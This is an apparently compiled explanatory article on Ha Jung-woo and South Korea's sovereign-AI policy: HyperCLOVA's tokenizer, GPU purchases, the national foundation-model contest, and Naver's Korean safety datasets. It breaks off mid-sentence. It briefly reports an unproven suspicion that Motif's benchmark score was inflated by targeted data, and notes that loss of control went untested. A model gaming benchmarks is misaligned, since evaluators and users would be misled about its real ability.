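# Ha Jung-woo on Korean sovereign AI and AI policy

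## Researcher at Naver and advocate of sovereign AI, to June 2025

Ha Jung-woo (하정우) is a South Korean AI researcher and official, known for arguing that Korea must be able to build and run its own advanced AI. Born in Busan in 1977, he earned three computer science degrees at Seoul National University and joined the internet company Naver in 2015. He led its Clova AI Research group from 2017 and its AI Lab from October 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. He later ran the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, the group's cloud-computing arm. On 15 June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung named him the country's first senior presidential secretary for AI (The Korea Times, 2025). He left in April 2026 to run for parliament in Busan (Digital Today, *Vacant presidential office AI post raises questions*), but lost. He returned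 on 31 August 2026 as standing vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, a minister-level post according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

Some of his best-known early research dealt with images. He co-authored *StarGAN* (2017), a system that uses a single network to alter a photograph in several ways, such as changing hair colour or apparent age. Earlier methods needed a separate network for each pair of categories. The first author did most of the work as an intern at Clova AI Research.

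### HyperCLOVA and the price of Korean text

Naver's large language model, HyperCLOVA, came out in 2021, a year after OpenAI's GPT-3. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Ha co-wrote, described it as a Korean variant of GPT-3. The largest version tested in the paper had 82 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), against 175 billion in GPT-3. A timeline in Ha's lecture slides, *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략* (2024; roughly, "The great changes brought by hyperscale AI and our response"), includes a larger HyperCLOVA with 204 billion. HyperCLOVA differed from GPT-3 in its training text. Korean made up less than 0.02% of GPT-3's, counted by characters. The Naver team gathered a corpus of 561.8 billion tokens, the units into which a model's text is cut, and 97% of it was Korean. Almost half of the corpus came from blogs and another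 15% from online communities, much of it the kind of material readily available to Naver, which runs Korea's main portal.

The results were good in Korean but uneven elsewhere. Given 70 film reviews labelled positive or negative, the 82-billion-parameter model classified new ones with 88.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for an older model trained specifically for the task. It scored 10.4 in Korean-to-English translation on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a dedicated system scored 40.3. The team suspected that the corpus contained too little English.

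The part of the paper most relevant to Ha's later argument concerns the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A model does a roughly fixed amount of work for each token, so the number of tokens largely determines how much computing a text needs and what a customer pays. GPT-3's tokenizer started from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and merged sequences that occurred often. An English letter takes one byte, while a Korean syllable block such as 한 takes three, and a tokenizer trained on little Korean will have merged few of those sequences. Korean also attaches particles and endings to nouns and verb stems, so one noun appears in many written forms. Kim and colleagues first used a program to mark where stems and endings meet, then trained the merging procedure on the resulting pieces.

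The sentence 나는 학교에 간다 ("I go to school") has seven syllable blocks, which take up 21 bytes without the spaces. A tokenizer that had merged no bytes would produce 21 tokens, while one that had learned 나 (I), 는 (a topic marker), 학교 (school), 에 (to) and 간다 (go) would produce five. At the same price per token, the sentence would cost less than a quarter as much with the second tokenizer.

Real tokenizers fall between those extremes. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024), by the Naver Cloud team behind HyperCLOVA's successor, compares several of them on 1,000 Korean web documents. The average document came to 676 tokens with Naver's tokenizer, 1,019 with Google's Gemma tokenizer and 1,420 with GPT-4's. At equal prices per token, GPT-4 would have cost 2.1 times as much as Naver's model for the same text. Naver trained its model on stretches of text up to 32,768 tokens long, enough to hold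 about 48 such documents with its own tokenizer and 23 with GPT-4's.

This saving is in tokens, so a foreign seller that charged less than 48% of Naver's price per token would cancel it out. Gemma's smaller gap also suggests that non-Korean developers can narrow it; Gemma's vocabulary had 256,000 entries, against Naver's 100,000. Kim and colleagues found that their tokenizer also improved quality on most tasks. In a test on small models of 1.3 billion parameters, those using it scored 58.7 at sorting news headlines by topic, against 48.3 with the plain byte method, but were slightly worse at translating Korean into English.

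With HyperCLOVA X, Naver largely gave up the idea of training a model almost entirely on Korean. Korean fell to about a third of the training data, with the rest split between other languages, mainly English, and computer code. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* closes its abstract by offering the model as guidance for other countries that want "their sovereign LLMs". Naver has since moved on from both models to ones that reason at length before answering, including the one described in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026).

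### What Ha meant by sovereign AI

Naver's *Sovereign AI, a crucial challenge of the AI era* (2024) defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to use its own data and infrastructure to develop and run AI that reflects its policies, culture, history and values. Naver then relaxes this standard, arguing that because countries differ in what they can build, the test should be whether the models they use reflect their norms and sustain growth, not whether local technology produced them. The looser standard suits Naver's commercial interests, since it hopes to sell such models abroad.

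In lecture slides from April 2024, Ha presented sovereign AI as a way to prevent cultural, technological and economic dependence and to keep the world's AI diverse. Before he widened the term in 2026, his case rested on culture, the economy and security, which call for quite different models.

The slides present the cultural argument as a loop. A model learns from data that carry one culture's knowledge, history and norms, then shows its users content with the same slant. Ha's example is the sea between Korea and Japan, which Koreans call the East Sea and such a model calls the Sea of Japan. Users exposed to that content write new text, which becomes training data. Yoo (2024), in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, quotes him calling AI "a projection of certain values" that come from the data and depend on where the data originate.

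The first half of the loop is easy to believe, and anyone can check it by asking a model what the sea is called. The second half is a prediction about how people's writing will change, and the slide includes no measurements of that change. HyperCLOVA X also complicates the claim about data. Two thirds of its training text was not Korean, and Naver's staff later shaped its answers with demonstrations and ratings from human annotators. If values can enter at that later stage, a Korean company could add them to a foreign model that outsiders are allowed to train further.

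Ha made the economic argument at length in *AI 전쟁* ("AI War"), a conversation with Han Sang-gi, an older AI researcher, published in July 2023. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne has translated excerpts on its page *AI war*. Ha thought people would soon reach most online services through a few conversational assistants, and he saw OpenAI's plugins, which connected ChatGPT to other companies' services, as a sign of this. He expected the world to divide into those who had very large AI models and those who did not, and the assistants to become "a black hole for all personal data". He therefore argued that Korea needed a competitive ecosystem at home.

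Ha thought Korea started from a strong position. He ranked it between sixth and tenth in AI overall but among the top two or three in very large models, because he counted only the United States, China, Korea and Israel as having any. By August 2024 he was telling Yoo that Korea was on the verge of losing the race, because France, Germany, Japan and Canada were spending billions of dollars to support their own industries. Trained researchers were also leaving. Both assessments supported his request for public money, but the change in tone fits what had happened in between, as more countries had acquired large models.

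The April 2024 slides list familiar dangers of generative AI, including fake news, new toxic chemicals, links to weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Beside the list, Ha concluded that the biggest threat was having no competitiveness in AI. He went further in the sequel to his book, *AI 전쟁 2.0* ("AI War 2.0"), also written with Han. According to Librairie Coréenne's *AI War 2.0*, he judged that if artificial general intelligence arrived within three to five years, a country that secured it on its own would have more power and influence than a nuclear-armed state. The book uses OpenAI's measure of general intelligence, which is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

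This claim depends heavily on the "if" and on the words "on its own". A Korean model of middling ability could satisfy the cultural argument, but the economic one requires a model good enough that Korean firms choose it over a foreign rival. The comparison with nuclear weapons applies only to a country at or very near the front, since a national model two years behind would confer no such power. The nuclear argument is the most dramatic of the three and the furthest from anything Naver had built.

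### DeepSeek and the bill for chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek upset assumptions about how much it cost to build a strong model. It reported pretraining its V3 model for about $6 million on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, a cut-down version of the chips American firms used.

Ha's first public response to DeepSeek was a privacy warning, posted on Facebook on 27 January. He wrote that its terms allowed it to collect users' keystroke patterns and rhythms, device identifiers and internet addresses, and to keep them on servers in China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Expert Warns "DeepSeek Collects Even Keyboard Input Rhythms"*. A day later, after introducing a paper on the model's architecture, he was more hopeful, saying that countries and companies with some accumulated skill could now compete with the American giants without spending on the same scale.

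At a ministry meeting on 5 February, Ha said that DeepSeek's published cost of about 8 billion won covered a single training run and left out both the failed attempts and the researchers, who cost some 2 billion won each. The Asia Business Daily's *Possible Korean DeepSeek with GPU Secured through Public-Private Investment* also reports that he wanted the state to help pay for 10,000 GPUs and press for open models in return. He said Korea could certainly match DeepSeek if it had more chips. That same week he told the National Assembly that 20,000 Nvidia H100s would cost about 1 trillion won, according to The Korea Times' *Calls grow for stronger AI infrastructure in Korea amid rise of DeepSeek* (2025).

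Ha used DeepSeek's low cost to argue that Korea could compete, and its less visible costs to argue that the state should buy chips. The two arguments are compatible, because a final training run may be cheap even when the experiments behind it are expensive, and chips last for many runs. But at the price Ha gave the Assembly, 10,000 GPUs would cost 500 billion won, about sixty times the cost of DeepSeek's widely discussed run.

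By 18 February he was describing the episode as part of a larger contest, in which the United States and China would each try to draw the world's developers to its own open models. He told a forum at the National Assembly Library that whoever dominated the open-model ecosystem would control most of the supply chain built on it. In The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Emergence Sparks US-China Open Source Hegemony Competition*, he advises Korea to strengthen its own open ecosystem and suggests helping Southeast Asian, Arab and Latin American countries digitise their records, which could then serve as training data.

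Ha developed these requests into a programme in *AI War 2.0*, which he wrote while still at Naver. It was published on 30 June 2025, two weeks after his appointment as a presidential secretary. Its proposals, as reported in Korea Economic Daily's *AI Chief Secretary Ha Jung-woo stresses in his book*, begin with a dedicated "Ministry of AI·Digital Innovation" that would plan national AI policy, hold its own budget and coordinate how other ministries adopt the technology. Ha considered a division inside the science ministry useless for this coordination, since no minister would take instructions from another ministry's vice minister. He also wanted a counterpart in the presidential office, though he described presidential secretaries as mere assistants who could not carry responsibility for policy.

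The book also calls for a data centre with 500,000 advanced AI chips by 2030, publicly backed and privately run, and for a national superintelligence institute where leading researchers could work solely on general intelligence. A defence AI fund would take 20% of the military research budget. The chip target shows how far his ambitions had grown. A science ministry survey in 2023 had found 1,961 H100s in all of Korea, and in February 2025 the government was planning to buy 30,000 advanced GPUs by 2026. At the price Ha had quoted, 500,000 chips would cost 25 trillion won, excluding buildings and electricity. Yet Microsoft alone had bought nearly that many chips of the H100 generation in 2024, 485,000 by an estimate cited in The Korea Times.

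### Duplication and self-interest

Those figures strengthen the complaint that national models duplicate, at great expense, what foreign firms already sell cheaply or give away. Under ordinary trade theory, a country should buy what others make better. When Lee chose his AI team, The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Twin Engines" Ha Jungwoo and Bae Kyunghoon* mentioned a milder concern that too much attention to sovereign AI could cause other important areas to be neglected.

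After DeepSeek, Ha replied that entering the AI field no longer took astronomical investment. In *AI War 2.0* he objects to executives who assume that they can simply build on a free open model, because "open source" in AI usually means the trained weights and some of the code, not everything that went into making the model (Librairie Coréenne reproduces the passage). A week before his appointment he also wrote that domestic efforts alone could not make Korea an AI power, and urged it to lead a coalition of middle powers worried about technological dependence.

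Naver answered the trade argument by saying that models improve as people use them, so an early lead can become a monopoly, and that a model built for one language needs less data and fewer GPUs than one built for all languages. The token counts give the efficiency claim some support.

The reply about open weights is only half convincing. A company that holds a model's weights can, if the licence permits, adapt it to Korean and keep running it whatever the supplier does next. But it cannot make the next version, which is a serious problem for anyone worried about dependence. *소버린 AI 동향 및 R&D에 대한 시사점* (Kim, 2024), a study from the state research institute ETRI, offers a neater answer. It separates sovereignty over data, models and technology, and allows open foreign models at the data level. Under that scheme, Korea could meet much of the cultural argument without training a large model from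 scratch. It could not meet the economic and security arguments that way, and those are the ones that need the 25 trillion won. Ha had said in 2023 that the big technology companies' spending on costly AI was unsustainable, yet two years later he was asking Korea to join in that spending.

The other objection is that his employer stood to gain. In his April 2024 slides, Ha openly presented sovereign AI as Naver's route into foreign markets. He told Yoo that the company's range, from cloud services to custom models, had already won contracts in Saudi Arabia and other countries wary of relying on America or China. The same slides list his public roles, which included chairing the AI and data subcommittee of a presidential committee on digital government, so he was advising the state on AI while running AI for a company that sold it. In The Asia Business Daily's *Niche Strategy Is the Solution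 to Capital Disadvantage*, Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, described sovereign AI as a possible competitive strategy for Naver and wanted public support to go to a consortium rather than particular firms.

In June 2025, eight days after choosing Ha, Lee nominated Naver's former chief executive Han Seong-suk as minister for small business. The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jaemyung Administration Ushers in 'Naver Era' with Consecutive Appointments* reported predictions that certain companies would benefit. The presidential office responded that Korea could escape its economic crisis only by discarding the notion of favouritism.

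In lectures shortly before his appointment, Ha argued that the government should secure AI chips and supply them to domestic firms in general, which would release their Korean models openly in exchange, according to The Korea Times. Rivals could then use the models that public money had helped to build. Naver was not the only company that wanted chips. At the February meeting where Ha asked for 10,000, the technology chief of the start-up Upstage said that Korean companies could produce something like DeepSeek with 15,000 chips and two years of concentrated work.

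The government later eliminated Naver from its own model contest, which is evidence against the crudest form of the charge, that Ha's move to the presidential office would secure his old employer's success. It does not refute the narrower complaint that a policy of buying chips for model builders benefits model builders, whichever of them wins. In June 2026, The Korea Times' *Upstage faces IPO uncertainty amid ex-presidential secretary's shareholding controversy* also reported conflict-of-interest claims over Ha's ties to Upstage, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

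## Korean models and computing power as government policy, from June 2025

When Ha joined the presidential office in June 2025, the government had already announced targets of 100 trillion won (about 73.5 billion US dollars at the exchange rate of the time) in joint public and private AI investment and 50,000 GPUs, according to BizHankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*. Ha did not control the money or the GPUs.

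### What the secretary could decide

Ha gave the clearest account of the post after leaving it, at a press conference on 31 August 2026. He said the secretary's office is a staff body that plans matters of national importance, then coordinates and supports the ministries that carry out the plans. The science ministry runs the contest for a national AI model, and the budget ministry draws up the budget. He described the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (the Council), which he had just joined, as the body that executes policy. Ministers and outside experts sit on the Council, which takes on projects that are too big for one ministry or spread across several.

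Even the Council works mostly by indirect means, two of which Ha named. The government's evaluation of each ministry now includes its results on AI, and the Council reviews AI spending and gives its opinion to the budget ministry, which makes the final decision. As secretary, Ha also chaired a group of chief AI officers, officials of vice-minister rank from each ministry.

This was close to the arrangement he had criticised in *AI War 2.0*. Instead of creating the separate AI ministry he had asked for, the government made the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, a deputy prime minister with more authority over other ministries. The science ministry, not Ha, therefore decided the contest's rules and eliminations, which caused most of the later trouble.

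### The action plan for 2026 to 2028

The clearest example of Ha's coordinating work is the Council's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the "Korea AI Action Plan", which is also the government's basic AI plan for 2026 to 2028. After the Council's launch in September 2025, its subcommittees and task forces held about 100 meetings in three months. Ha's group of chief AI officers discussed the draft, and in December he told The Asia Business Daily that "we" had developed it with the ministries as a roadmap that gave each of them tasks and schedules. The final version followed in February 2026, after public consultation.

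It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a lead ministry and a deadline. The science ministry leads 121 of them. Some are broad, such as taking first place in "physical AI" (robots and other machines that act in the world) by 2030. Others are specific and contentious. One would let AI developers train on a copyrighted work first and pay later if no market exists for the rights to it, unless the owner had objected.

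The plan directs the science ministry to open a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026 and to acquire at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028. In his book, Ha had proposed much the same institute, but he had wanted 500,000 GPUs by 2030, ten times the plan's target. The plan acknowledges that the state's planned supply is too small for a country that wants to be third in the world.

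The timetable was tight, with four fifths of the recommendations due in 2026, including 81 by the end of March. Ha left in April. When he returned, he called the plan the Council's greatest achievement so far, but regretted that urgent tasks had not advanced enough during a gap in leadership. His former post had been vacant for part of that time.

### Chips for the state and for companies

Ha explained in Kim Dong-won (2026), *하정우 부위원장 "AI 모델만 잘해선 3강 못 간다"*, that he put chips first because Korean companies and university laboratories lacked the computing power to train models. The government used a supplementary budget to buy 13,000 GPUs. They were still being installed in December 2025, and Ha expected start-ups and researchers to begin using them through credits and vouchers in the first half of 2026.

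On 31 October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs: up to 50,000 for the government, about 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai Motor, and 60,000 for Naver. Most of these chips are therefore outside the government's control. Ha told The Asia Business Daily that companies would use theirs according to their own strategies, though the state could reduce their investment risk by creating demand through vouchers and public projects. He rejected the suggestion that Korea was getting chips Nvidia could not sell to China, and said the company had a two-year backlog of orders.

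If Nvidia fills its orders in turn, chips ordered that autumn would arrive around the end of 2027, so the headline figure is a poor guide to what Korea could run in 2026. On 31 August of that year Ha said that the government had secured many GPUs but still not enough. He also considered it risky to depend entirely on one supplier and wanted to bring Korean-made AI chips into use.

### A contest for a national model

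The science ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model Project in 2025 to produce Korean general-purpose models that could compete with the world's best. It chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, NC AI, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and planned to eliminate teams at each evaluation until two remained.

Lee Seong-yeop (2026), in *국가대표 AI, 모두의 AI 그리고 프런티어 AI의 구분*, describes the two main requirements. To count as independent, a team must have real capability of its own in the core stages of development, including model design, data and pretraining (the first and largest round of training). The model should also reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best. In return, each surviving team was to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. The package also included 10 billion won for jointly bought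 copyrighted works, 3 to 5 billion won a year for preparing data and 2 billion won a year for recruiting researchers from abroad.

In an early 2026 column for Herald Business, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote that the eventual winner would receive more than 200 billion won in public money and asked whether a language model was worth it. The column converts this sum to 73.5 billion dollars, but 200 billion won is roughly 150 million dollars, about 500 times less. The larger figure is the dollar value of the entire 100 trillion won pledge. Even with the correct figure, she has a point that Korea would have to keep paying to stop its model from falling behind, and that small Korean models that supplement open foreign ones would be cheaper.

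The ministry cut Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. NC AI's scores were too low. Naver Cloud failed the independence test, which concerned who had trained a model's weights. Its model processed images with a component whose trained weights came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver Cloud had done more than any other company to popularise sovereign AI in Korea, and it would have done better under its own looser standard of 2024.

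The ministry ran an additional selection to fill the gap, and another start-up, Motif Technologies, won. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026), in *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, reports that five of the eight judges had sat on earlier panels, including three who sat on the panel that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry told parliament in October that it would look into the overlap.

### The model that scored highest and lost

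The second evaluation, announced on 18 August 2026, eliminated Motif. Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that the company's Motif 3 model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The index combines nine tests and gives the most weight to agent tasks, coding and scientific reasoning. According to the ministry, the score put Motif 3 tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31.

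The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. Another 15 came from the National Information Society Agency, a public agency that tested the models on Korean, mathematics, safety and other subjects. The remaining 60 depended on human judgement. The ministry at first released only the top scores and averages, which *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) reports. It released the full results on 27 August, after Motif had objected, and *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (Lee Seung-hyun, 2026) gives Motif's marks in each part.

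| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the four | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean public agency's tests | 15 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 (LG AI Research) |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.6 (LG AI Research) |
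| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 68.8 | 70.6 (SK Telecom) |

Upstage scored 69.9 and LG AI Research 69.0, so Motif missed third place by 3.2 points. Motif came last in every part except the index.

Motif at first accepted the result. Yoo Sun-hee (2026) reports in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'* that it objected nine days later, though it ruled out taking part in the third round. One of its complaints was that the scoring had shrunk its lead over LG AI Research from 16 points on the index to about 4 in the marks. Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, defends the smaller gap as a sensible correction for an uncertain measure.

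A simpler explanation, which fits the published marks, is that the ministry multiplied every index score by 0.25. A model would then have needed a score of 100 to earn all 25 points, on an index where 47 ranked tenth in the world. Most of the points would have been unattainable, so the judges' opinions decided the order. If the ministry had given the best of the four models full marks and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 79 points, and LG AI Research, with just under 78, would have been eliminated instead.

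That does not make the alternative rule fairer, because it would have given far more influence to a private American company's index, which Lee says tests only English text. He argues that teams would then spend public money on climbing a foreign leaderboard. He also defends judging usability as a technical matter, since users notice unreliable tool use, invented answers and failure to recover from mistakes, which short tests often miss. But he concedes that written assessments by ten people decided 35 points, and that their reasoning is hard to reproduce. He would replace impressions with measured success rates on set tasks.

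Motif's index score has also come under suspicion. AfterQuery, an American company that supplies data and training methods for improving weak benchmark results, announced that it was the model's only data partner. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, told Seo Hyo-bin (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*, that the data were meant to make the model better at agent tasks in general, and that this raised its scores. Both accounts could be true, and no one has established any cheating, but comparing the model with and without AfterQuery's data would help settle how much of its lead came from general ability.

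The ministry's position was strongest on procedure. An official said that the teams had agreed to the extra weight on usability and that the ministry had published it in advance, according to Seo Hyo-bin (2026), *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"*. But the ministry handled Motif's objection badly. Motif had attached a six-page statement, and the ministry replied in September only that the objection was dismissed, as Edaily's *6장 입장문 냈는데…독파모 이의제기에 돌아온 정부 답변은 '기각' 한줄* (2026) reports. The ministry promised to explain its reasons later.

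### Ha's verdict and a second programme

Ha returned to government during this dispute and did not take Motif's side or the ministry's. On 31 August he said that, after two rounds, the government needed to ask whether the contest was still a valid method and how else Korea might narrow the gap with the frontier, rather than whether a particular company had done well or badly. He was more critical on 8 September, saying in Ahn Se-jun (2026), *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임"*, that both evaluations had shown shortcomings and that Council experts would work with the ministry to improve the criteria, the method and how the project was run.

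Ha made his own suggestions at an industry event on 6 October, stressing that they were personal and not government policy. According to Kim Dong-won (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "독파모, 시험 점수 넘어 실제 선택받는 모델 돼야"*, Ha proposed judging models partly by how often developers around the world choose them for their own agents and services. He said benchmarks alone could not show whether a model was competitive. He also wanted to consider how reliably models worked and whether they could help defend against cyberattacks.

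Ha said that teams should offer smaller models too, because a large one is expensive for a company to run on its own servers. Teams can make these by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. This is a partial answer to Hickok, since a good small model needs a strong large one to learn from. The large one could be foreign, but then the case for calling the small model independent would be weak. On the same day, Ha urged public bodies to be the first buyers of Korean AI products, so that companies would have sales and working examples to show customers abroad.

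By then the ministry had changed course. On 2 October its second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that the contest would continue and that the third evaluation would choose the final two teams. But the government would also invest about 4.7 trillion won in a separate frontier AI programme and expect private investors to put in a similar amount. Ryu's explanation amounts to a criticism of the original design. He said that giving each team 1,000 GPUs would not let any of them catch up with the frontier, and that the companies and experts he had consulted agreed that Korea should concentrate its resources (Ahn Se-jun, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

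The new sum is more than twenty times the 200 billion won that Hickok cited for the contest. Lee Seong-yeop had warned in August that a parallel programme could duplicate the contest's goals and support, and suggested turning the contest itself into the frontier project. Bae's answer is that the frontier programme is meant to push the limits of Korean technology, while the contest is meant to get Korean AI into use across industry and society. This lowers the contest's ambitions, since it began with a target of 95% of the world's best performance. According to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모* (Lee Na-yeon, 2026), the ministry planned to invite proposals as soon as parliament passed the 2027 budget. It expected to choose whom to fund around February 2027, when the third evaluation is also due to finish.

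### How close Korea is to third place

The government wants Korea to be one of the world's top three AI powers, after the United States and China. In December 2025 Ha placed Korea in a "third group" with Britain, France, Canada and Singapore. He cited a ranking by the British company Tortoise Media that put Korea fifth, and called third place fully achievable. He said that if Korea could not take third place alone, it might form a top-three alliance with other middle powers. He argued that Korean products did not have to beat Chinese ones on price or performance, because some countries would pay a little more for a supplier they considered less risky.

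By October 2026, Ha ranked Korea about third in frontier AI development. Bae went further, telling parliament that the second evaluation had consolidated Korea's position as third in the world, according to Seo and Ahn (2026), *'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다"*. He was answering Park Jeong-ha, an opposition member who complained that the results fell well short of the government's publicity.

The best independent support for third place is the Artificial Analysis index, because the company runs all the tests itself. In August 2026, Korea's Motif 3 was the strongest model from any country outside the top two. But Korea's position depended on that one model, which the government had just removed from its own contest. The three remaining teams were at least ten points behind it. Bae also cites Stanford University's AI Index 2026, which lists eight notable Korean models in 2025, the third-highest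 number of any country. That number gives little indication of how far Korea's models are behind the leaders.

The country in third place may also be far behind the one in second. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies, but thought that about 5 trillion won of public money, with matching private investment, could bring Korea close to the best Chinese models. That is a clear retreat from the contest's aim of producing models nearly equal to the world's best.

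In November 2026 Ha said that Korea should be a "meaningful third", not just third. Kim Gwang-woo (2026) reports in *"그냥 3위 아닌 의미 있는 3위"* that Ha meant a country that can keep developing AI, use it to solve hard problems in industry and society, and help as many people as possible share in the gains. This better explains why the ranking should matter, but Ha set no numerical targets, so nobody could show that Korea had missed the goal.

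His October proposal to count how often developers choose Korean models would be a more demanding test, and the early signs are poor. Hickok noted that Korea was not among the top ten countries in an analysis of open models by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In September, Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models.

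## Safety research at Naver and the AI Basic Act, 2023 to 2026

While still at Naver, Ha co-wrote two papers on keeping Korean chatbots from giving harmful or prejudiced answers. The problem was already familiar in Korea, where a chatbot called iLuda was suspended soon after its launch in 2021 because of its abusive language, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Both papers came out in May 2023, with Hwaran Lee of Naver's AI Lab as first author. Ha was one of 13 authors on the first and was listed last of six on the second, a position that often goes to a senior researcher.

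### Sensitive questions and Korean prejudices

*SQuARe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) covered questions that users ask without meaning harm but that a model can easily answer badly. A model might take sides when asked "Should school meals be free of charge?" or make a prediction when asked "Should you invest in Samsung?" Other questions have a clear ethical answer that a model might get wrong, such as whether to give up a seat to an elderly passenger. The team wanted replies that were harmless without being evasive, so it did not accept flat refusals. An acceptable reply about Samsung was that share prices are hard to predict and investors should be careful.

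The researchers collected 18,566 titles from popular news stories, public petitions and a daily list of social issues. HyperCLOVA, Naver's 2021 language model, turned the titles into questions and then wrote acceptable and unacceptable answers by imitating examples. The team hired 258 crowd workers to check and label the results, with three people judging each item. After each round, the team retrained a classifier on the new labels and used it to select the answers whose labels were hardest to predict, so that the workers spent their time on unclear cases. Three rounds produced 49,313 sensitive questions, with 42,629 acceptable answers and 46,028 unacceptable ones.

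To test the data, the team had a model write eight answers to each question and kept the one the classifier rated most acceptable. Human judges found that this cut HyperCLOVA's unacceptable answers from 45.1% to 20.8%, and those of a late-2022 version of GPT-3 from 22.4% to 7.8%. The filter does not change the model, which must generate eight answers for every one shown. The classifier matched the human labels only 74.6% of the time. The workers often disagreed about what was acceptable, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

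These results complicate Ha's cultural argument for sovereign AI. HyperCLOVA was trained almost entirely on Korean text, yet even with the filter it did only slightly better on Korean questions than the American model did without one. Lee and colleagues point out that OpenAI had since trained GPT-3 further on instructions and human ratings, while their version of HyperCLOVA had not been trained this way. Korean examples helped both models, which suggests that a country can add some of its norms to a foreign model after it is built.

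The second dataset, *KoSBi* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023), deals with prejudice against social groups. Its list of 72 groups in 15 categories is based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the rules of Korea's human rights commission. HyperCLOVA generated sentences about these groups that were meant to be neutral, then safe and unsafe sentences that might follow each one. Another 200 crowd workers labelled the results. The dataset has 34,214 sentence pairs, and about half of the second sentences are labelled unsafe. Some are unsafe only in context, such as "Yes, that is true" after a claim that a group is always lazy.

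A translated English dataset would miss some of these cases. For example, a model might continue the sentence "The new manager grew up in Jeolla", a region in the south-west of Korea, with "so get everything he promises in writing". A Korean reader would recognise a regional prejudice, even though the sentence contains no offensive word. A dataset made for Americans might cover African Americans or Republicans, but there would be no reason for it to include people from Jeolla. KoSBi has eight groups for region of origin, including Jeolla.

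Korean training data was not enough on its own either. Classifiers trained on five earlier Korean datasets, which mostly contained open abuse, scored between 38 and 53 out of 100 on KoSBi's test, while the best one trained on KoSBi scored 71. That classifier had an advantage because its training data was the same kind of material as the test, but the gap is still large. The team did not compare KoSBi with translated English data.

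Choosing the safest of eight sentences reduced unsafe output by 16 percentage points for GPT-3, 15 for the 82-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA and 18.5 for a smaller version. The classifier rated the larger HyperCLOVA's first continuation safe 83% of the time after a safe opening sentence, but only 34% of the time after a prejudiced one. The filter would also be affected by a weakness in the labels, because outsiders made most of the judgements about prejudice against disabled people and people aged 65 or older. Only one of the 200 workers reported a disability, and only two were 65 or older.

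Both papers are about harmful or biased text. Neither tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, or whether it might escape its operators' control. Leaving out those dangers was reasonable for a model as weak as the 2021 HyperCLOVA, but the method would not extend easily to them, because crowd workers who can recognise a prejudiced sentence cannot tell by reading whether a chemical recipe works or what a model will do with access to a company's servers.

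### What the AI Basic Act requires

South Korea's general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, covers a wider range of risks. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* describes how the National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024 with broad support from both main parties, despite the turmoil over President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. The Act merged 19 separate bills. Ha was still at Naver when the Act passed, but he was the presidential secretary for AI by the time it took effect on 22 January 2026.

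Much of the Act is industrial policy. Of the 46 articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), 17 concern developing the technology and its industry, while six set out the main duties of AI companies. The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. According to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system is high-impact if it can significantly affect human life, safety or basic rights and operates in a listed area. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, school assessment and decisions about public services. The government can add others by decree.

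A bank's loan-screening system would therefore probably qualify, while a chatbot that made prejudiced remarks about people from Jeolla would not qualify merely by doing so. The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the duties:

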